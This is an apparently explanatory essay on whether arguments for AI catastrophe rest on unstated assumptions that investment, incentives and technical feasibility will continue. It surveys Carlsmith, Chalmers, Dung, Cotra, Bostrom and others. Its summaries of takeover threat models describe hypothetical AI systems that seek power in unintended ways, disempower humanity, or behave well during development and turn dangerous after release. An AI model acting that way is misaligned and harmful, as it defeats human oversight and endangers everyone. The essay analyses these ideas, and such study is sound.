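# Business-as-usual assumptions in arguments for AI catastrophe: investment, incentives and barriers to capability

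## What arguments for AI catastrophe take for granted

A catastrophe argument is an argument that future artificial intelligence may kill or permanently disempower humanity, or cause harm on a comparable scale. Much of the debate over such arguments is about whether advanced AI systems would have goals that conflict with human ones, and whether people could keep control of them. Both questions matter only if someone builds such systems, so catastrophe arguments also need premises about whether that will happen. The usual premises are that investment in AI will continue, that companies and states will keep wanting more capable systems, and that nothing in principle prevents such systems from existing. These are business-as-usual assumptions, which are often unstated premises that the conditions now driving AI development will persist.

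### Two claims in one argument

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the case for catastrophe to the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then classifies the ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful. Either plateau would make the first premise false. If AI systems do become extremely powerful, survival depends on their having harmless goals, or on people being able to detect and disable the dangerous ones.

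Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power (research, hacking, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
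2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
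6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Premises 1 and 2 concern whether dangerous systems get built, and premises 3 to 6 concern the harm they could cause. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument in much the same way when it restates Carlsmith. It lists timelines and capabilities under "preconditions", separately from its claims about misaligned goals and power-seeking.

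The argument that developers will build powerful AI overlaps somewhat with the argument that it will be dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of the philosophical arguments, traces part of the danger to competition between companies and between governments, which can speed up development at the expense of safety. So the incentives that lead developers to build powerful AI are also a reason to expect them to release it carelessly. If those incentives weakened, both arguments would lose some support.

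### What counts as catastrophe, and as dangerous capability

Authors define catastrophe differently. Bales and colleagues define a catastrophic risk as one that involves globally devastating harm, or a threat to human existence, autonomy or potential. An existential catastrophe is worse and rarer, and Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Cappelen and colleagues use "existential risk" for three outcomes: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but let people run their private lives, and they reserve "catastrophe" for cases in which AI systems kill millions or more. They point out that doom is less probable under a stricter definition, so two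 people who give different probabilities may not disagree.

Terms for AI capability are used even more loosely. Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, usually means a system that matches people at roughly all cognitive work, though Carlsmith lists several rival uses and says the term sometimes just means "the big AI thing". He prefers an economic standard for human-level AI, under which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence, a term which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, means an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.

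Danger might begin below both levels. Carlsmith's first premise requires superhuman skill only at some tasks that confer power. He deliberately set that bar low, knowing it would include systems that may not threaten anyone. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future without superintelligence, in which millions of roughly human-level AIs control large parts of the economy and of the world's weapons. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) moves further from the idea of a sudden takeover with its "accumulative" hypothesis, in which lesser harms gradually weaken economic and political structures until a shock causes irreversible collapse. The threshold matters because a lower one takes less money, time and scientific luck to reach.

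### "If someone builds it" and "someone will build it"

A person can accept that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone and still think that nobody will build it this century. That person accepts a conditional claim and rejects an unconditional one. Write B for the event that someone builds dangerously capable AI by a certain date, and C for a catastrophe that such AI causes by then. The relation is

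P(C) = P(B) × P(C | B),

where P(C | B) is the probability of catastrophe given that the AI exists. With invented numbers, a 40% chance that someone builds it and a 25% chance of catastrophe if they do give 10% overall. News that investors are leaving AI might cut the 40% to 20%, and the overall figure to 5%. The 25% could stay where it was.

Some authors argue only about what would follow if AI became powerful. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) assumes a general AI able to dominate humanity and identifies two dangers: the system may use its power against people, or whoever controls an obedient system may hold far more power than any present technology gives. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. A collapse in funding could make such arguments less urgent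 but could not refute them.

In spoken debate, people tend to merge the two claims. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps what speakers said about AI risk as chains of steps. Its largest group of pessimistic chains on misaligned superintelligence, 14 chains from 12 speakers, starts with AI systems becoming vastly more capable and pursuing goals at odds with human welfare. A smaller group of 6 chains from 4 speakers starts with AI quickly reaching and passing human intelligence. Both groups start from growth in capability, and none of the mapped steps support it. The chains are condensed summaries, and the speakers may have defended the point elsewhere, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that people often assume business as usual without stating it.

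### How developers make frontier models, and why it costs so much

The way developers build AI systems explains the assumption about money. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and it gains its skills through training rather than from rules written by hand. In training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of data, typically having it predict the next piece of a text, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each attempt to improve the next prediction. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a reward signal scores the attempt, and the training program changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

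Each of these adjustments takes arithmetic operations, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute. To supply it, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) needs thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates the hardware cost of a training run by multiplying the hours the chips work by their depreciated cost per hour, then adding 23% for the networking that joins them. As an illustration, 10,000 chips running for 100 days make 24 million chip-hours, which at two dollars an hour cost $48 million, or about $59 million with networking.

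The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Across the whole development of selected models, including experiments, the same study found that computing hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, research staff (including their equity) 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. Chips and data centres are long-lived assets, so buying them counts as capital expenditure. Much of that spending comes before anyone knows what the finished model can do or earn.

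Developers pay for more compute because it has produced better models. Researchers have found that a language model's accuracy improves predictably as its training compute grows, and they call these patterns scaling laws. Cappelen and colleagues use these laws as evidence that general AI is coming, but note the objection that planning ability may not come from scale at all.

Developers can improve AI systems by using more compute or by finding better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute combines the two. If a company uses ten times as much training compute as before, and its new algorithms need only a third as much compute for a given result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. A halt in spending would not by itself halt algorithmic progress, although researchers need salaries and chips for their experiments.

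### Three assumptions that can fail separately

The investment assumption is that people with money will keep paying for larger and better AI systems. The incentive assumption is that companies and states will keep having reason to want more capable AI. The no-barrier assumption is that logic, physics and computational complexity allow AI powerful enough to be dangerous.

The assumptions about investment, incentives and barriers can fail separately. Suppose a company plans to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one. The investment assumption fails if the directors are eager and the design would work, but lenders refuse to fund it because they doubt that customers will ever repay the cost. The incentive assumption fails if the money is available and the design would work, but a new law makes the company liable for any harm the model does, and the directors decide to sell cheaper,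 weaker products instead. The no-barrier assumption fails if the company trains the model and it gains nothing important, because no machine could have the ability the directors wanted, whatever the budget.

The company would find this last case hard to recognise, because a disappointing training run looks the same whether the cause is an in-principle barrier, which no effort could remove, or a practical barrier such as poor data or a bad method, which more work next year might remove. The assumptions are logically independent, but they affect one another. For example, a few disappointing runs or a law against large runs would frighten off investors. Cappelen and colleagues run into this overlap when they try to separate technical from cultural plateaus. They observe that science itself needs the right investment, talent and norms, so a field that stalls for lack of funds does not fit neatly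 into either category.

### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

A precise treatment of what might stop AI short comes from well before the present spending. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a machine better still, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into explicit premises. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He attached the proviso "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument, which runs:

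1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers supports premise 1 by appealing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight, and to the prospect of emulating a brain. He supports premise 2 by arguing that most ways of making AI can be improved once they work. Premise 3 rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most important assumption in that step and admits it might fail, for instance because each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one.

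Chalmers's conclusion is only about capability. He does not try to settle whether superintelligence would be good or bad, so anyone who uses his conclusion to argue for catastrophe still has to add the second claim, about harm.

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He gives three examples. The first is disasters, such as a nuclear war, which might set technology back enormously. The second is disinclination, since people might lose the wish to build more intelligent machines as the prospect came closer. The third is active prevention, which could be legal, financial or military.

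The examples rest on the principle that anyone who has a capacity, is motivated enough to use it and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will use it. If they don't, the reason must be their motivation or their circumstances. Chalmers therefore divides defeaters into motivational ones (disinclination and active prevention) and situational ones (disasters and shortages of resources).

Chalmers argues that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters". He doesn't count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be nearly trivial. Anyone can safely predict that something will happen unless something prevents it. His narrower definition commits him to the view that people have, or will have within centuries, the capacity to start a process that leads to superintelligence. If intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level,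 that ceiling doesn't count as a defeater but makes one of his premises false.

Chalmers's premises thus include the no-barrier assumption, and the incentive assumption amounts to the absence of motivational defeaters. Investment is harder to classify, because Chalmers concedes that a lack of resources might count either as a circumstance that blocks a capacity or as a sign that the capacity never existed. The distinction between motivation and circumstance is also unclear here, since a lack of funding is a circumstance for engineers but a matter of motivation for financiers.

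Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. He discussed resources in only a few lines. He wrote that most feedback loops in nature stop for lack of energy or the like, but that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+, and that "something similar" applied to financial resources. He gave no figures to support this. Such brevity was reasonable in 2010, when he believed that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Now that a good part of developers' progress comes from buying chips, the claim needs far more support than he gave it.

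Bales and colleagues doubt that defeaters offer much comfort. They argue that a disaster severe enough to permanently end progress towards superintelligence would probably be a global catastrophe itself. They also argue that unwillingness and attempts at prevention are likely to stay local and temporary so long as no global body can enforce a permanent moratorium, because going ahead brings military and commercial rewards. The point about disasters is hard to dispute, but it does not apply to investment, since investors can stop funding AI without a catastrophe. The point about unwillingness is a judgement about how strong the incentives are, so its strength depends on the evidence about them.

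### Possible in principle, and possible by a date

The no-barrier assumption is modest, which makes it easier to defend than people sometimes suppose. Evolution produced human brains blindly, and Bales and colleagues read Chalmers's appeal to evolution as a reason to think that no in-principle barrier stops humans from producing the same level of intelligence artificially. Arguing that AI could exceed that level takes a further step. Carlsmith points to the constraints on the brain: it must fit in a skull, it runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, against roughly two billion cycles a second for a modern processor. A faster clock does not by itself mean greater intelligence, but the comparison makes it hard to believe that human brains are at the limit of what physics allows.

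Showing that something is possible in principle doesn't establish when it will happen. Limits of present methods, data, chips, power or money could keep it out of reach for a thousand years. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years of writing. When critics objected that the AI of the day was nowhere near human level, he answered that this might count against forecasts of a few years or decades, but hardly against one of centuries.

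Carlsmith's first premise is that systems of the kind he describes will become "possible and financially feasible" by 2070, and he put the chance of that at about 65%. He also expected people to become able to create agents that rival their own abilities, but only "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress", which is close to Chalmers's list of defeaters. Cappelen and colleagues consider a span of a few thousand years, so they can treat a shortage of training data, or the need for a new kind of model, as a problem for the coming decades that has little bearing on the millennia after. The three arguments therefore depend on business-as-usual assumptions to very different degrees. A fifty-year shortage of investment would probably defeat a forecast for 2070 but barely weaken a claim about the next few thousand years.

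## The case that dangerously capable AI will be built by default

Most people who warn of an AI catastrophe expect somebody to build dangerously capable AI unless something prevents it. Some of them argue for this at length, while others take it for granted so that they can discuss what would happen next. One of the fullest defences comes from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argued in 2024 that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He means that people will lose for good the ability to determine their own future, either because they are extinct or because they live under AI systems much as chimpanzees now live under humans. The first two of his five premises are about building:

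1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by 2100.

### Whether humanity could build it

Dung calls an agent capable of something if it would succeed by trying. Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, is capable of beating an ordinary player even if he chooses to lose. Likewise, an AI system is capable of disempowering humanity if it would succeed whenever it tried. Humanity as a whole can't try in the ordinary sense, so Dung counts it as capable of building such AI if such AI would exist once key companies, states and individuals put enough effort into building it and little enough into stopping it. His first premise therefore leaves open whether they will make the effort.

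His threshold for dangerous AI is about as low as Carlsmith's, partly because there could be very many such systems. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running it, so a developer with enough chips to train one could probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, which would work without tiring and coordinate almost instantly.

Dung's main evidence that people could build such AI by 2100 is the record of scaling. When OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the strongest models, he observed that models had improved at nearly every task of interest as they grew, and that nobody had identified an important capacity that scale did not improve. He also relied on a 2020 projection by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the compute available for training the largest models would grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. She expected computing to get cheaper, and developers to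 be able to spend more as the economy grew and AI became more important. Dung adds that if scaling is not enough, there is still time for a new idea, since 2100 is further in the future than the field's founding in 1956 is in the past.

Dung's first premise draws on Cotra's projection and so inherits its assumption about investment. Dung concedes that a large economic disruption, for instance after an all-out nuclear war, could halt or reverse technological progress, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. He tells readers either to lower their confidence in the premise to the extent that they expect such a disruption, or to treat the whole argument as conditional on its absence. He has in mind a collapse that stops technological progress in general. A slump confined to AI companies would not obviously make humanity incapable, in his sense, of building the AI, since key actors could still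 build it if they tried hard enough.

The plausibility of both premises depends on how much effort counts as enough. In Dung's sense, humanity may be capable of digging a railway tunnel under the Atlantic, but nobody has paid for one. Allowing more effort makes the first premise easier to accept but the second harder to defend, because someone must then be willing to make that effort.

Carlsmith's first premise is stricter because it requires dangerous systems to be financially feasible as well as possible. He defends it only briefly, mainly by reporting forecasts. In a 2017 survey, experts gave a median probability of more than 50% that by 2066 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. With a different wording the figure was just over 30%, and when the question was about the full automation of labour it was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith calls these views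 inconsistent and puts little weight on the exact numbers. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI in 2043 when asked in 2020, and in 2033 when asked in 2025. So large a change in five years makes these forecasts poor evidence for any particular date, though both dates fall well before 2070.

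Researchers at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, have made a more detailed case. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, state five assumptions behind the company's approach to safety:

- Developers will go on building frontier AI within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future.
- AI capabilities will not stop advancing when they match those of the most capable people.
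- Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI systems that automate research could set off accelerating growth, in which better AI speeds up the work of improving AI.
- General capabilities will not jump suddenly so long as compute and research effort grow gradually.

Shah and colleagues treat these as planning assumptions and often claim only that they are plausible, because a company that wants safety measures ready in time has reason to prepare for short timelines even if it thinks longer ones are more likely.

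They use "the current paradigm" to mean scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding algorithms that make better use of them. They consider two ways the assumption could be false. The paradigm could stall before it produced dangerous capabilities, or developers could abandon it for something better.

Shah and colleagues use past trends to argue against the idea that AI progress will hit a wall. The training compute of frontier models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, faster than mobile phones or solar power spread at their peak. The compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Shah and colleagues think both rates could plausibly continue for five years, and would be surprised if the extra compute, data and algorithmic progress stopped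 producing meaningful gains.

If both rates continued for five years, effective compute would grow roughly 185,000-fold. Fourfold annual growth would multiply training compute by 4⁵, or about 1,000, and halving the compute requirement every eight months would multiply what each operation achieves by 2^(60/8), or about 180. If training compute stopped growing and algorithmic progress kept its pace, the increase would be only about 180-fold. Even that may be too high, because the pace of algorithmic progress seems to be closely tied to investment.

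Shah and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that power, chips and data would probably be enough for a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4's. They acknowledge that this shows only what is technically feasible. Whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required would depend largely on whether the models they built along the way kept improving and promised large returns. Shah and colleagues think developers might spend that much because pay for labour makes up more than half of world output, so the reward for automating it would be extraordinarily large.

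They doubt that a new paradigm will take over soon, because companies have built data centres for the present one and many workers have trained in its methods. While the present paradigm keeps making progress, investing in an unproven alternative looks risky and slow, and they know of no mature alternative that comes close. They concede that the argument isn't decisive, and that rising computing costs would increase the reward for finding a cheaper approach. But a cheaper approach would hardly be reassuring, since it would let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less money.

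Shah and colleagues support the assumption that AI has no human ceiling by pointing first to tasks at which machines already surpass everyone. The best chess program they cite is rated 3643, while the highest-rated human in history reached 2882, a gap that implies the program would score about 98.8% against that player. AI systems also surpass people at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins. Because AI systems are becoming more general, Shah and colleagues expect superhuman ability to appear in more and more tasks. They also say they looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the level of the most capable people and did not find one.

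They describe this last piece of evidence as "somewhat anecdotal". The examples from games are solid, but a chess program can play millions of games and learn from a clear result each time. Running a company or planning a military campaign produces few such results. The examples refute the idea that human ability is the upper limit on every task, but they don't show how far AI will exceed people at the tasks that confer power.

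### Why someone would go ahead

Dung's second premise goes from the claim that humanity could build AI capable of disempowering it to the claim that it will. One of his reasons is the incentive to build powerful AI. AI that could do most human work would have almost limitless financial value, and armed forces that relied on human labour alone would be at a disadvantage against rivals that had automated. He regards these incentives as entrenched because large companies and governments have already put enormous sums into AI. People don't need to want AI that can disempower humanity specifically, as long as they want AI to be as powerful as possible, because he expects the most powerful systems to have that ability.

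Dung's other reason is that many actors would eventually be able to build general AI. New algorithms are hard to keep secret and compute gets cheaper, so abilities that only a few companies have at first spread to many governments and companies, and at some point to ordinary citizens. Dung thinks that once small groups could build general AI by themselves, even tight political coordination and surveillance could not stop all of them. He adds that if today's algorithms are nearly good enough, better hardware would at some point make general AI possible even if dedicated AI research stopped.

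This makes his argument less dependent on frontier developers' budgets than it might seem. Training the most capable model has become much more expensive, but reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time. If investors abandoned AI when it was nearly dangerous, the remaining gap would shrink as chips got cheaper. If they abandoned it much earlier, cheaper chips might not be enough, since somebody would still have to make the scientific advances and pay for the experiments.

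Dung considers the objection that international agreements have kept nuclear weapons in check. He replies that a state has used them in war, others have since come close, and more countries have acquired them despite non-proliferation agreements. He also thinks nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI would be. A nuclear programme is so large and expensive that few actors can attempt one and others can monitor it. The weapons also add little to economic growth, and nobody disputes that they are dangerous.

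Dung's contrast between AI and nuclear programmes is clearest for a future in which AI has spread. As long as frontier training needs vast data centres, it resembles a nuclear programme in that few actors can afford it and others can see what they are building. The contrast therefore gives more reason to think that governments could not stop the hundredth dangerous system than that they could not stop the first.

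Another objection is that nobody gains by building a system that would disempower its builders too. Dung answers that the danger of a particular system will rarely be obvious, partly because new abilities are hard to predict, so if there are many builders, some will probably underestimate it. Bales and colleagues add that a system might behave well during development and become dangerous only after release, so even builders who cared about the risk could go ahead in good faith.

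Bostrom has defended more general versions of these ideas. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he proposed a "technological completion conjecture" that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture includes no timeline and requires only that research continue. It applies only to possible technologies, so anyone who uses it to predict superintelligence must also show that superintelligence is possible.

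Bostrom relies on investment more directly in his argument about the speed of progress. As Bales and colleagues explain, he expects AI to improve quickly when much effort goes into improving it and the problem is not too hard. He expects that effort to grow as more capital and researchers enter the field, and later as AI systems contribute to the work.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) helps to explain why the restraint of most people might not be enough. It describes the present world as being in a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that some would act destructively even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing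 under these conditions, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely.

This is a business-as-usual assumption about politics, because it supposes that policing and global governance will stay roughly as weak as they are now. The concern about individuals and small groups fits technologies they can use, such as an easily made weapon, but it fits frontier AI less well while only a few large companies can train it. In the near term, weak coordination between states matters more, since a government that restrains its own companies cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same.

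### Whether the systems people want are the dangerous ones

People could have an incentive to build powerful AI without having an incentive to build AI that might seek power. Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate advanced capabilities such as research and strategy, but he argues that they will have reason to do it with systems that make plans and understand what gaining power would achieve.

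He starts with reasons to doubt this. Translating languages and classifying proteins, for example, don't seem to require that kind of planning. Specialised systems may do many jobs better than general ones. When he was writing, in 2021, most AI systems lacked one or both of these properties. Because systems that plan are dangerous, developers might also prefer other kinds.

On the other side, he gives most weight to the usefulness of planning. Someone who creates and sells a product, runs a scientific experiment or pursues a military goal has to choose actions by predicting their results, often in new situations that leave little room for trial and error. An AI system that couldn't do this could take over much less of the work. Thompson, an economist, explains the same demand by the effort it takes to give instructions. A lawyer whose car makes an odd noise asks a mechanic to fix it, because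 working out the repair himself and then describing it would take more effort. An AI system that can find its own way to a goal saves its users the same effort.

Carlsmith thinks developers might also produce planning systems without particularly wanting them. The cheapest way to automate many different jobs might be to train one system with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each job. Planning could also arise by accident in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text. He counts these cases as "incentives" in an extended sense. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

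He warns against putting too much trust in such reasoning. People have often inferred that a machine would need the same abilities humans use for a task, and he thinks those inferences have a poor record. For example, he found it unclear whether the AI system that mastered the strategy game StarCraft used high-level planning, which one might have expected the game to require.

Developers could also divide planning among several systems. To do a chief executive's long-term planning, one system might propose plans, another predict their effect on earnings, and a third judge whether people would consider them legal and ethical. No single system would aim to maximise the company's profits, but together they would behave as if they did. People could also do some of the work, including oversight. But as the AI systems got faster, people would slow the process down, and companies would be under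 pressure to automate the human work too. Carlsmith writes that he would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

Demand has since moved in the direction Carlsmith expected. Thompson mentions coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic says one of them can work continuously for several hours on a task with thousands of steps. Companies clearly want AI that pursues a goal over a long series of actions. This supports the part of Carlsmith's claim about planning. It gives weaker support to the part about understanding power, because coding may not require that understanding.

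### Arguments that take the building for granted

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued in 2022 that misaligned AI would more likely than not take over from humanity if three assumptions held:

- **Racing forward.** AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
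- **Human feedback training scales far.** Developers train a single model on many difficult tasks, such as programming and forecasting, and reward it according to human judgement and other measures of performance. With larger models and harder tasks, this method eventually produces AI that can advance science and technology by itself, and that can become more powerful still.
- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations, but take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

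Cotra finds it plausible that this kind of training scales far, but doesn't defend the claim in the essay. She adopts the assumptions about racing and safety, without claiming they are true, to work out what would happen if nobody took more than the obvious precautions. Writers on AI strategy call a closely related exercise "nearcasting", in which they suppose that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's.

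She leans towards expecting a race. She says many safety researchers hope that companies will push ahead until they reach a dangerous zone and then become more careful. She is less optimistic because she expects that, if enormously powerful AI is possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race to build it, and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. She allows that people around the world might coordinate, given a lot of preparation and some consensus about the danger. She leaves her full reasons for another occasion, so the essay is little help in judging how likely a race is.

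Her assumption about safety effort affects only P(C | B), the probability of catastrophe once dangerous AI exists. If companies became more cautious, they might lower that probability even if they built the same systems.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if any group builds artificial superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. That claim doesn't depend on investment, incentives or the absence of barriers. But they also want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which makes sense only if people can be stopped from building it, and is urgent only if they would otherwise build it before long.

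*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* makes a milder claim, that disaster is likely by default if today's development methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. Both claims are conditional on current methods. If a long slump in investment gave researchers decades to find different methods or understand AI much better, someone could build superintelligence without meeting either claim's conditions.

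A person can also accept that dangerously capable AI will be built and reject the claim that it will lead to catastrophe. Thompson thinks people will probably create highly capable AI because it will be useful, investment is growing fast, and the United States and China have a strong incentive to race. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that this AI will be misaligned, seek resources and be stronger than humans. In his economic model, it still has reason to leave people alive and working if they can punish it, if they can flee to a rival system, or if it cares enough about what they will produce in future. He concludes that the worst outcome requires all three protections to fail together.

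### From "possible and profitable" to "someone will build it"

People are usually expected to build the AI they can build because it would be profitable, but part of the value of automated labour would go to customers. If several developers sold equally good systems, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them, and investors might never recover the cost of training. So the huge value of human labour doesn't by itself show that the people who pay for the data centres would gain from automating it, even though the world would.

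For the argument to work, the most profitable systems would also have to be the dangerous ones. If customers paid well for reliable AI of moderate ability, and only a little more for something much stronger, companies could make large profits without building dangerous systems. Dung doesn't address this possibility when he says that there are incentives to make AI as powerful as possible. Carlsmith is more careful, and his argument from the usefulness of planning makes a large overlap between profitable and dangerous systems likely, because so much valuable work consists of pursuing goals in a complicated world. Even so, only sales can show how much customers will pay for each further gain in ability.

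Dung's appeal to the number of possible builders is stronger, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that n actors are able to build dangerous AI, and that each does so with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If twenty actors each have an independent 5% chance of building dangerously capable AI, the chance that at least one of them does is about 64%. If one company holds back, the chance only falls to about 62%.

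The calculation depends on the actors deciding independently. Twenty companies that borrow from the same lenders, buy chips from the same few manufacturers and obey the same few governments might all stop for the same reason. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 5%, the same as for a single company. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the technology has spread to many countries and small groups, as in the world Dung describes, but a poor one while a handful of companies with common suppliers and investors do most of the frontier training.

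A long period strengthens the argument much as a large number of actors does, because an actor that holds back in one decade may go ahead in the next. The inference from "possible and profitable" to "someone will build it" is therefore fairly secure for Bostrom's conjecture, which has no deadline, and for Dung's if the technology spreads well before 2100. Over the next decade or two, the inference depends much more on what a small number of companies, investors and governments decide.

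In the table, "argued" means the author gives evidence or reasons for an assumption, "merely stated" means the author adopts it with little or no defence, and "not needed" means the author's claim could be true without it.

| Author | Investment continues | Incentives persist | No barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung | Argued, from projected trends | Argued | Argued, mainly from scaling |
| Carlsmith | Merely stated, with forecasts by others | Argued for planning systems, merely stated for automation in general | Argued briefly, from the limits of the brain |
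| Bostrom, on the conjecture and the default condition | Merely stated | Argued, from varied motives and weak governance | Not needed, since the conjecture covers only possible technologies |
| Shah and colleagues | Argued, as plausible until 2030 | Argued briefly, from the value of labour | Argued |
| Thompson | Argued briefly, from past growth | Argued briefly | Argued briefly, from recent progress |
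| Cotra | Merely stated | Merely stated | Merely stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

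## The case that capability will hit a barrier

Dung and Shah et al. expect AI to become more capable largely because it has done so up to now. Critics give two reasons why it might stop. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that AI cannot reach the human level even in principle. Some AI researchers expect only that today's methods will stall, and leave open whether better ones would get further.

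### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics object to the idea of superintelligence because they deny that there is a scale of intelligence on which a machine could score higher than any human. As Cappelen and colleagues explain the objection, intelligence involves learning, reasoning, language, creativity and other capacities, which may not combine into one property with a definite size. A developer might improve a system at one task after another without making it more intelligent overall. Cappelen and colleagues also mention Bostrom's answer that speed, at least, is easy to compare, so a machine that had the same thoughts as a human, but a trillion times faster, would be superintelligent in a clear sense.

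Chalmers answers by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". The new version requires a capacity G such that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with still more. People must also be able to build systems with more G than they have themselves, and some capacity H that people care about must rise along with G. For example, G might be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning. If good programmers build better programmers, both skills increase rapidly, whether or not they amount to intelligence.

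Chalmers admits that the link between G and H is a separate question for each capacity, and he finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy. In a catastrophe argument, H would be a capacity such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A system that is good at programming is probably also good at hacking, but it's much less clear that it would be more persuasive. The objection weakens the step from an intelligence explosion to superhuman power of every kind. It has little effect on Carlsmith's argument, which relies only on particular abilities.

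In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey that sets out to rebut the sceptics, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss the related view that intelligence is a messy collection of rules of thumb, each suited to one task. They reply that a machine that had mastered all of our rules of thumb would still be dangerous. That is true, but it doesn't explain how anyone would build the machine. If every skill needed its own rules of thumb, developers might have to add them one by one, and progress would be slower than the idea of intelligence as a single scale suggests.

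### Gödel, Penrose and Dreyfus

Older arguments hold that human minds do something no computer can. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem to argue in 1961 that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, because a human mathematician can see the truth of a statement that the machine can't prove. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules.

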